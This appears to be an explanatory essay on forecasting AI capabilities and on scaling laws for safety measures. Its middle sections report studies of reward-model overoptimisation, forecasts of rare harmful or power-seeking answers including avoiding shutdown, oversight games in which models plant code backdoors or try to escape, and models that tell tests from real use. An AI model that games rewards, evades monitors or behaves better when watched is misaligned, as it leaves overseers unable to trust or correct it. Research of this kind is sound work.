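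They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that this is purely an observation, since release dates are not used to estimate horizons. They also see no reason to expect the same relationship between length and difficulty for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty again rose little with length at around 50 or 100 hours, horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement, while if it rose steeply, progress would seem to stall.

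The line also applies only to a certain kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, but the levels were very different. Horizons for this kind of computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Even within software, the human times come from people who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so an hour of METR's task time may correspond to only a few minutes of work by an experienced employee.

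A note published by METR (2026), written by one of the 2025 paper's main authors, describes further limits. Some work is worth handing over to AI only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a 99 percent horizon. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be harder for people to fix.

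### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids depending on one set of tasks with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the combined benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues into different units. Their method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, then adjusts all of them together until this formula matches the recorded scores as closely as possible:

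Score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models link their tests. When an old benchmark stops distinguishing between the best models, a new one can replace it without interrupting the series. The formula also explains why single benchmarks give an uneven picture of progress. A gain in capability that raises a model's score from 1 to 8 percent on a hard benchmark would raise it from 26 to 74 percent on an easier one of the same steepness.

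The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that ECI units have no outside meaning. A horizon of 12 hours suggests roughly what a model can do, while an ECI of 166 does not. Lee reports that score for GPT-6 Astra, and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so which model is at the frontier depends on the ability being forecast.

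Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and it estimates growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra scored 166 about 13 months later, which is close to that trend.

Progress inside Anthropic may have been faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's own version of the index and included unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that share very uncertain.

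Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. If the finding is right, forecasters who tracked only training compute would have missed the change, and those who tracked only public models might have too.

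### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how long a horizon an AI would need to take over a leading developer's coding, then calculates when the trend will reach that length. In April 2026, it estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

The calculation depends heavily on whether each doubling is as hard as the one before. There is a good argument that doublings get easier, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. The AI Futures model represents the change in difficulty with a "doubling difficulty growth factor". As an example with invented numbers, suppose the horizon is 16 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and research inputs grow steadily, so that a doubling that is 10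 percent harder takes 10 percent longer.

| Change in difficulty with each doubling | Time to a horizon of one working year (7 doublings) | Time to 130 working years (14 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent easier | 21 months | 31 months |
| None | 28 months | 56 months |
| 10 percent harder | 38 months | 112 months |

In the first row, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. Forecasters can hardly distinguish these cases using past data, because all three curves start out nearly the same. According to METR's note on limitations, changing this one factor can move the arrival of an automated coder in the AI Futures model from 2028 to 2050. The required horizon is another guess, with the same role as the compute requirement in biological anchors. Measuring ability directly leaves fewer steps between data and forecast, but a forecaster still has to decide what length of benchmark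 task corresponds to replacing a programmer.

### Surprises in both directions

Forecasters can also compare their expectations with the results of 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark measures how efficiently an AI system learns to act in unfamiliar, puzzle-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of about 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released in March and 30 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 percent with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, also rose sharply.

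A straight-line extrapolation from the first ARC-AGI-3 scores would have been badly wrong, yet Astra was close to trend on the ECI. Both results are consistent with the ECI's formula, in which a score near zero can soon climb steeply. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an ability is far off. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of work in 11 valuable fields, including biology and cybersecurity, on which the best model scores 12 percent. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that current models fail, so that figure is of little use for predicting the score a year from now.

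Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from forecasters with good track records, found that experts' forecasts of benchmark progress were too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, reports that METR's finding about Anthropic surprised METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, thought that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. The same post puts the acceleration several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

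Forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low, but forecasts that treat those scores as a measure of useful work may be too high. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. These data cover only four months at one company, but the gap is what one would expect if real tasks require context and judgement that METR's original suite leaves out.

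### What forecasters gain and lose without compute

A measured trend includes every source of improvement, which is its main advantage over forecasts from compute. Reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning all raise a model's time horizon, and forecasters don't have to convert these gains into FLOP. GPT-5 was hard to place in a ranking by training compute, but METR could plot its time horizon like any other model's. Outsiders can also measure a public model without knowing how its developer trained it.

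The trend in METR's time horizon reflects growth in chips, spending, research staff and, increasingly, AI assistance, and it will continue only if these keep growing or one makes up for another. Kwa and colleagues expected that slower growth in compute could flatten the trend and that automated research could steepen it, but the trend alone cannot show whether either will happen. A regulator cannot use the horizon as a trigger before training, because it can be measured only once there is a model to test, whereas a developer knows in advance how many chips it has reserved. METR's horizon is also for software tasks. To forecast help with biological weapons in the same way, evaluators would need a series of comparable measurements of that ability, starting with models too weak to be dangerous.

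A break in the trend would also take time to notice. Suppose horizons double every four months, and a forecaster sees a clear sign of change only when the latest model's horizon differs from the trend line by at least a factor of two. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, that gap would take eight months to appear. If it shortened to two months, the gap would take four months to appear, and the horizon would have quadrupled by then. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single measurements, so an evaluator might notice sooner, but only if developers kept releasing models and the test suite still had tasks that those models failed.

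## Scaling laws fitted to safety measures

A forecast of a model's capabilities is not enough to predict how safely it will behave. Some researchers have therefore fitted curves directly to safety measures instead of to loss or capability, for example to how often a model gives a dangerous answer. The best-tested of these curves show how the measure changes as a developer optimises harder against one reward or as users send more queries, rather than as training compute increases.

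### Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, raising the score eventually stops improving the answers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when the answers stop improving.

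Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the three OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of them to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. They optimised either by best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own parameters.

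To put both methods on one axis, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score is

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *α* reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. With best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Halving *β* doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

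The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. *β* fell as proxies grew, and for reinforcement learning a single *α* fitted every size. A developer could therefore use small reward models to predict how far a model can be optimised against a larger one before the true score starts to fall. The amount of training data had a less regular effect, and adding data helped little below about 2,000 comparisons. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

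Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000. This was a true advance prediction, but it extrapolated less far than the increase in *n* suggests. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so its square root, *d*, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

The setup also ignores any difference between the labels people give and what they want. The models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down once models can do so, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

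*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the paper found that the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the missing law for data. They derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

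√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit the developer sets on the divergence. That limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. If data are the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40 percent.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, with an *R*² of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 for noisy ones. But for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the formula (0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They have not tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model, since they only selected among or reweighted answers from a fixed one.

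A developer could use these curves to decide when to stop optimising. Neither Gao's team nor Aouad's reports that anyone used one to decide whether to release a model.

### From a small test to a large deployment

If a model passes 1,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

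1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model produces the harmful output, either from the probabilities it gives to tokens or by sampling many answers.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest *p* and convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

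The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with floods, record temperatures and other rare extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which −log *p* of the worst query shrinks by a fixed factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. With invented numbers and a factor of 0.7:

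| Number of queries | −log *p* of the worst query | Probability that it produces the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 9% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average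 error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error here, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

Most of these probabilities were tiny because they were for one exact sentence, so a fiftyfold error is less alarming. In a smaller but more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key ingredient. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50 percent in three cases out of four.

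The team also forecast misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On questions where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecast was off by 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Answers to these questions may not match what a model does when it can act.

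The method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, but a determined attacker will adapt. The extrapolations also reach only about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the same kind over a much shorter distance, using 30 percent of 7,725 queries to predict the risk on the other 70 percent. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that extreme-value forecasts of its worst case become accurate. A model with an accurate forecast can still be high-risk, but its developer would then know to hold it back.

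Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, intended their method to inform release decisions. Their paper does not report one that it informed.

### Weak overseers and strong models

If future models become more capable than their developers, people may need weaker, trusted models to supervise them, which is one form of scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of this oversight depends on the capability gap between the supervising and supervised models. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a player rated 400 points above its opponent wins about ten times as often as it loses.

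They then plotted these ratings against general capability, for which they used Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between answers. They expected a flat stretch while a model is too weak to play, a straight rise, and another flat stretch once it plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed all three phases. In the oversight games, the lines had very different slopes:

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
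|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change to a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, the escaping AI does not | 9.4% |

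The debate judge chooses between two options, so random guessing would succeed half the time, and the debate figure is barely better than that. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers.

The last column comes from a calculation about nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general capability, and that both roles gain one point for each point of general capability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of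 the time. With three equal steps, all three succeed 56 percent of the time. If overseers have no initial advantage, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

Nobody ran such a chain. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue and that failures at different steps are independent, but a model may miss the same flaw as its predecessor. The opponents were ordinary models told to play a part. Engels and colleagues suggest that, with more realistic games, the failure rate could serve as an estimate of the probability that people lose control of a powerful AI. For now the method is a research result, and the differences between games are a reason to doubt that oversight has a single scaling law.

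### Honesty, misalignment and evaluation awareness

A developer planning its next model would most like to know how safety changes with training compute or model size, but these trends have been less regular. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy from honesty by first establishing what a model believes, then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Models trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, so a forecaster who used accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have wrongly predicted an improvement.

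In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether larger models fail more consistently. They usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. A model that reliably pursued the wrong goal would have high bias. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions as size increased. On the hardest questions its share tended to rise, though that trend is noisy. In every setting they tried, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer.

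The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They are extrapolating far from multiple-choice questions and coding tests with known answers. Variance can also make up a growing share of error while total error falls, as happened here. The researchers themselves expect bias to dominate where developers have specified the training objective badly.

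One trend looks more encouraging, though it may not continue in much larger models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) examines whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which a monitor could then read for signs of trouble. Among models of up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones were more likely to follow an edited chain of reasoning to its changed conclusion on problems that needed many steps. On two-step problems, larger models were increasingly able to answer without writing anything down. A much larger model might manage the longer problems that way too, so its reliance on written reasoning could fall where the trend predicts a rise.

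Researchers disagree most directly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in models' internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use. They reported that this signal grows as a power law in model size, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and that the law can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. But they tested only one or two sizes of some model families, and they excluded Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected these had been trained on benchmark data.

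In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) measured more model sizes per family on the same test questions. On a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1, the signal in Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 at half a billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and ended at 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. These results make the power law a poor guide to a new family, but they do not refute it for the families it was fitted to, because the two papers mostly cover different models.

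A strong internal signal also may not affect what a model does. The strongest signal in Manek's study, 0.87, came from a one-billion-parameter Llama model that did no better than chance when asked directly whether a prompt was a test. Neither paper on evaluation awareness describes a release decision that used its results.

Jones's method for forecasting rare failures can correct for a test that is too small. But if a model recognises test queries and behaves better on them than on real ones, the method will predict too few failures, however many queries the testers use.

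## Who discovered scaling laws, and whether safety-motivated researchers sped it up

The smooth curves behind these forecasts and policies became widely known through a paper that Kaplan's team at OpenAI published in January 2020. Several members of the team went on to found Anthropic, and they say they both believed in scaling and worried about safety. Critics hold them responsible for bringing dangerous AI closer. How much credit or blame they deserve depends on what other researchers already knew in 2020 and what those researchers would have done without the paper.

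### Learning curves before 2020

Researchers were using cheap training runs to forecast expensive ones by 1993. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, faced a practical decision at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Training a new network to read handwritten digits on all 60,000 examples would take three weeks, and they wanted to know beforehand whether it was worth it. They assumed that as the number of training examples *l* grows, the error on new examples falls towards a floor *a*, while the error on the training examples rises towards the same floor:

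Test error = *a* + *b*/*l*<sup>*α*</sup>

Training error = *a* − *b*/*l*<sup>*α*</sup>

The two errors then add up to 2*a*, and their difference follows a power law. Cortes and colleagues estimated the three constants from three measurements on smaller training sets. They predicted that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one, then ran the full training and got a result close to the prediction. Unlike Kaplan's later formula, theirs included a floor on the error, but it covered only the amount of data, for a network of fixed size.

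The term "scaling laws" is old too. *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, by Müller, Finke and colleagues, used a supercomputer to test "universal asymptotic scaling laws" that the theorist Shun-ichi Amari and others had proposed. As the theory predicted, the error of small networks with plenty of data fell in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of training examples.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese technology company Baidu, used roughly 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Their paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported power laws in all four. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, where theory had suggested 0.5 or 1, so real applications improved much more slowly than expected. For models that predict the next word, the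 exponent was 0.066, which means ten times as much text cut the loss by about 14 percent. Two quite different network designs had nearly the same exponent. Better designs lowered the loss at every dataset size but did not increase the exponent.

Hestness and colleagues wanted to know which investments in data and computing would most improve products. They suggested using the curves to estimate how much compute a target accuracy would require, but they did not fit a scaling law for compute. They treated model size separately, searching for the best size at each amount of data, which required training many large models.

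Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. With *n* for the amount of data and *m* for the number of parameters, its core is

Error = *a*/*n*<sup>*α*</sup> + *b*/*m*<sup>*β*</sup> + *c*

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their scaling formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. Using models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, they predicted the error of the full-sized models, typically to within 5 percent. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters and trained on 100 million words, and they did not study how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. DeepMind's Chinchilla team fitted a formula of the same form in 2022.

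Kaplan's paper came out four months later. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues say that the Rosenfeld paper appeared after they had finished their own work and makes similar predictions. If so, two groups independently found how loss depends jointly on data and model size, at almost the same time. Kaplan's team added a law for compute and tested transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, almost 40 times as many as Rosenfeld's largest. They also found that changing a model's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, so a developer could concentrate on size.

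Kaplan's team expected similar laws to hold for images, audio and video. Later in 2020, Henighan and others at OpenAI extended the work to other kinds of data. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss using a version of the compute law that includes an irreducible loss, and it credits that version to Henighan's team.

| Work | What its law covered | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues, 1993 | Data, with a floor | Model size and compute |
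| Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Data, in four fields | One formula for data and model size, and a law for compute |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | Data and model size, with a floor | Large models and a way to divide compute |
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | Data, model size and compute, for transformers | A floor and the right division of compute |
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 | Compute, with a floor, beyond text | The right division of compute |
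| Hoffmann and colleagues (Chinchilla), 2022 | Data and model size, with a floor and a better division of compute | Accurate constants in the third fit |

No single team discovered scaling laws. Kaplan's team has the best claim to discovering the law for compute and showing that it held for transformers at a useful scale. That result mattered most to developers because they pay for compute. Dario Amodei, a member of that team, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. This is a fair claim about how much scaling could improve language models, but researchers had known about the power laws themselves for decades.

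### What the researchers wanted

The 2020 paper gives no safety motive. Its discussion section covers possible theories, other kinds of data and ways to train larger models, and concludes that "big models may be more important than big data". The evidence that safety motivated the work therefore comes mostly from Amodei's later statements and from who worked with whom.

Amodei traces his belief in scaling to Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition for a year from 2014. His task was to build the best possible speech recogniser, which had nothing to do with safety. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that his models had improved consistently whenever he added layers, trained for longer or used more data. He then saw the same pattern in video games and robotics. GPT-1, the language model Alec Radford built at OpenAI, convinced him that predicting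 text was "halfway to everywhere", because the model could do many other tasks with a little extra training.

His accounts differ on when he became convinced. He told Patel that he formed his view between 2014 and 2017 and that GPT-1 settled it, but he told the venture capital firm a16z that the moment was GPT-2, in 2019. He was speaking from memory, as the head of a company whose reputation rests partly on having seen scaling early, so his accounts are better evidence of the general direction of his thinking than of exact dates.

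Contemporary documents support part of the story. The 2017 paper by Hestness's team cites a 2016 speech paper by Amodei and others in which errors fell as a power law with more data. Amodei also told Patel that Baidu's scaling group was an offshoot of this speech work. If he is right, even the 2017 paper was not fully independent of his work.

Scaling became linked to safety at OpenAI. Amodei described the two as snakes coiled around each other. He and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, were among the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which they first tried on simple simulated tasks. In 2019 Amodei said that his team wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss values with it. He later gave Patel a similar reason for wanting stronger models. In 2018 OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed having two models debate each other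 while a person judged, but the models of the time could not argue coherently enough to test the idea.

On this account, safety researchers needed larger models to experiment on. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). Kaplan's paper thanks him and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological-anchors forecast, for discussions or comments on drafts. But Ilya Sutskever and Radford also advanced language models, and wanting to make AI more capable was reason enough to do so.

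Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the 2020 research, while Amodei "provided guidance", so we can't assume they shared his motives. Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and the paper's discussion of a theory like that of gases suggests scientific curiosity. Funders concerned with AI risk supported some later work. Open Philanthropy partly supported Kaplan's work on *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), and Survival & Flourishing paid for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). This funding shows that some safety funders considered the subject worth studying, but it doesn't explain why Kaplan and McCandlish started.

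### From the paper to GPT-3 and Anthropic

OpenAI put the law into practice within months with GPT-3. Amodei led the model's development, according to the biography on his website. He reportedly pressed to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer that Microsoft was supplying, although some colleagues doubted this would work and others wanted to scale more gradually. The law supported his position because it predicted that performance would keep improving with much larger models and that most of any extra compute should go into model size.

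Amodei and his group left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He told Fortune (2023) that they shared two beliefs more strongly than most people there. One was that models would keep improving almost endlessly with more compute. The other was that scale alone would not give a model good values, so developers also needed to work on alignment. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders presented Anthropic as a way to bring together people who had already worked on both scaling and safety.

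Five of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper also co-wrote an early Anthropic paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). It applied the same approach to alignment and found that simple measures, such as prompting a model to be helpful and honest, worked better as models grew. The paper supports the founders' claim that they meant to combine scaling and alignment research, though it came after the decision to build GPT-3.

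### How much sooner large models arrived

The case that these researchers made little difference runs as follows.

1. Rosenfeld's formula already contained nearly everything a developer needs to divide compute. Anyone who combined it with the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND* could have calculated the best model size for a budget, as DeepMind later did.
2. Companies had a commercial reason to do that calculation. Baidu was already looking for ways to predict which spending would improve its products, and the calculation became more valuable as training runs became more expensive.
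3. Other developers were already building larger models. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. The previous record was therefore about 17 billion, roughly 11 times the size of GPT-2 and little more than a year after it.
4. Another developer would therefore soon have found the law and built something like GPT-3 without OpenAI.

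The first step is convincing for the law itself. With Rosenfeld's formula in print, somebody would probably have published a compute law for transformers within a year or two. The last step is weaker, because a company that knows the law won't necessarily pay for a large model. Baidu's team had published power laws for language models in December 2017, and Google had invented the transformer that year and had far more computing power than OpenAI, yet neither company trained a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. They lacked the conviction that a smooth fall in loss would lead to general ability, and the willingness to risk a supercomputer's worth of computing on it.

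Amodei's explanation supports this. He told Patel that other researchers concentrated on their immediate problem and did not think about scaling in general. Robotics researchers, for example, lacked data but concluded that scaling did not work. Language suited the idea better because text needs no labels and predicting the next word is a ready-made training objective, whereas in reinforcement learning somebody has to design one. In 2020 Amodei expected further scaling to work but wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient. Since even he hesitated, a sceptical executive elsewhere might have waited much longer to scale up.

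Other companies imitated GPT-3, announcing models of similar size about a year later. They had OpenAI's published recipe and proof that it worked, so they would probably have taken longer without GPT-3. If nobody else was already close to building such a model, GPT-3 brought models of that size forward by at least a year. The growth rate in step 3 gives a similar figure, because at that rate the largest earlier models would have taken a little more than a year to grow tenfold. Both figures are rough, and the growth was partly a response to GPT-2, whose development Amodei had also led.

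The law also saved compute directly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer who trains a larger model and stops early needs 65 percent less compute to reach a given loss than one who trains a smaller model until it has almost stopped improving. That is a 2.9-fold saving, or about eight months of progress if the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year. But the estimate relies on Kaplan's own law and on a guess about how researchers usually train. The law also misled developers. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, a smaller model trained on more text could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute. At the same growth rate, the wasted compute equals about five months of progress, which cancels much of the saving.

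Published estimates of the acceleration are imprecise. One critic of Anthropic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but offered no calculation. That guess covers the whole company, including its fundraising and product decisions. In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a reader estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The reader cited the race it set off between Google and Microsoft and the rise in OpenAI's valuation, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The reader called this a best guess and did not convert it into time.

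It seems plausible that the decision to build GPT-3 sped up progress by about a year, and that publishing the scaling law sped it up by a few months at most. Whether that year's lead lasted depends on what limited later progress. If the main limit was the supply of chips, a later start would have left the field less than a year behind by now. If it was investors' confidence, the delay could have grown, because each successful model helped to pay for the next.

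### Whether the speed-up helped safety

Christiano has given the most explicit defence of research that advances both safety and capabilities, though he was defending RLHF, not scaling laws. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he stands by his reasons for working on it from 2017 to 2020, but denies that such work is automatically good. He argues that RLHF added little to the value of AI products at the time, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as its value grew. Researchers who worked on it also gained practical experience that later alignment methods would need.

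He also argues more generally that safety researchers are a small part of the field, that they are not trying to speed it up, and that each additional researcher contributes less when many are already working on the same thing. If, to use invented numbers, they made up 2 percent of researchers and each advanced capabilities half as much as an average colleague, they would account for 1 percent of progress. Ten years of their work would then bring AI forward by about five weeks, which even a modest benefit to safety could outweigh.

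Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn this presumption, and scaling laws seem to be such a case. Kaplan's team looked for the least compute needed to reach a given loss, which is capabilities research whatever the motive. Few people were trying to scale language models to the limit in 2019, so the argument from diminishing returns is also weak. People who cared about safety led the effort, so their share of the whole field is a poor measure of their influence.

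In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture rejects two defences of advancing capabilities. The first is that doing so causes little harm if others would soon make the same advances. The second concerns overhangs, which are unused potential, such as cheap chips that nobody has yet used for a large training run. It holds that developers should use this potential gradually so that society does not face a sudden jump later. Conjecture replies that acceleration does more harm than it appears to, and that an argument for it should have to be more than plausible.

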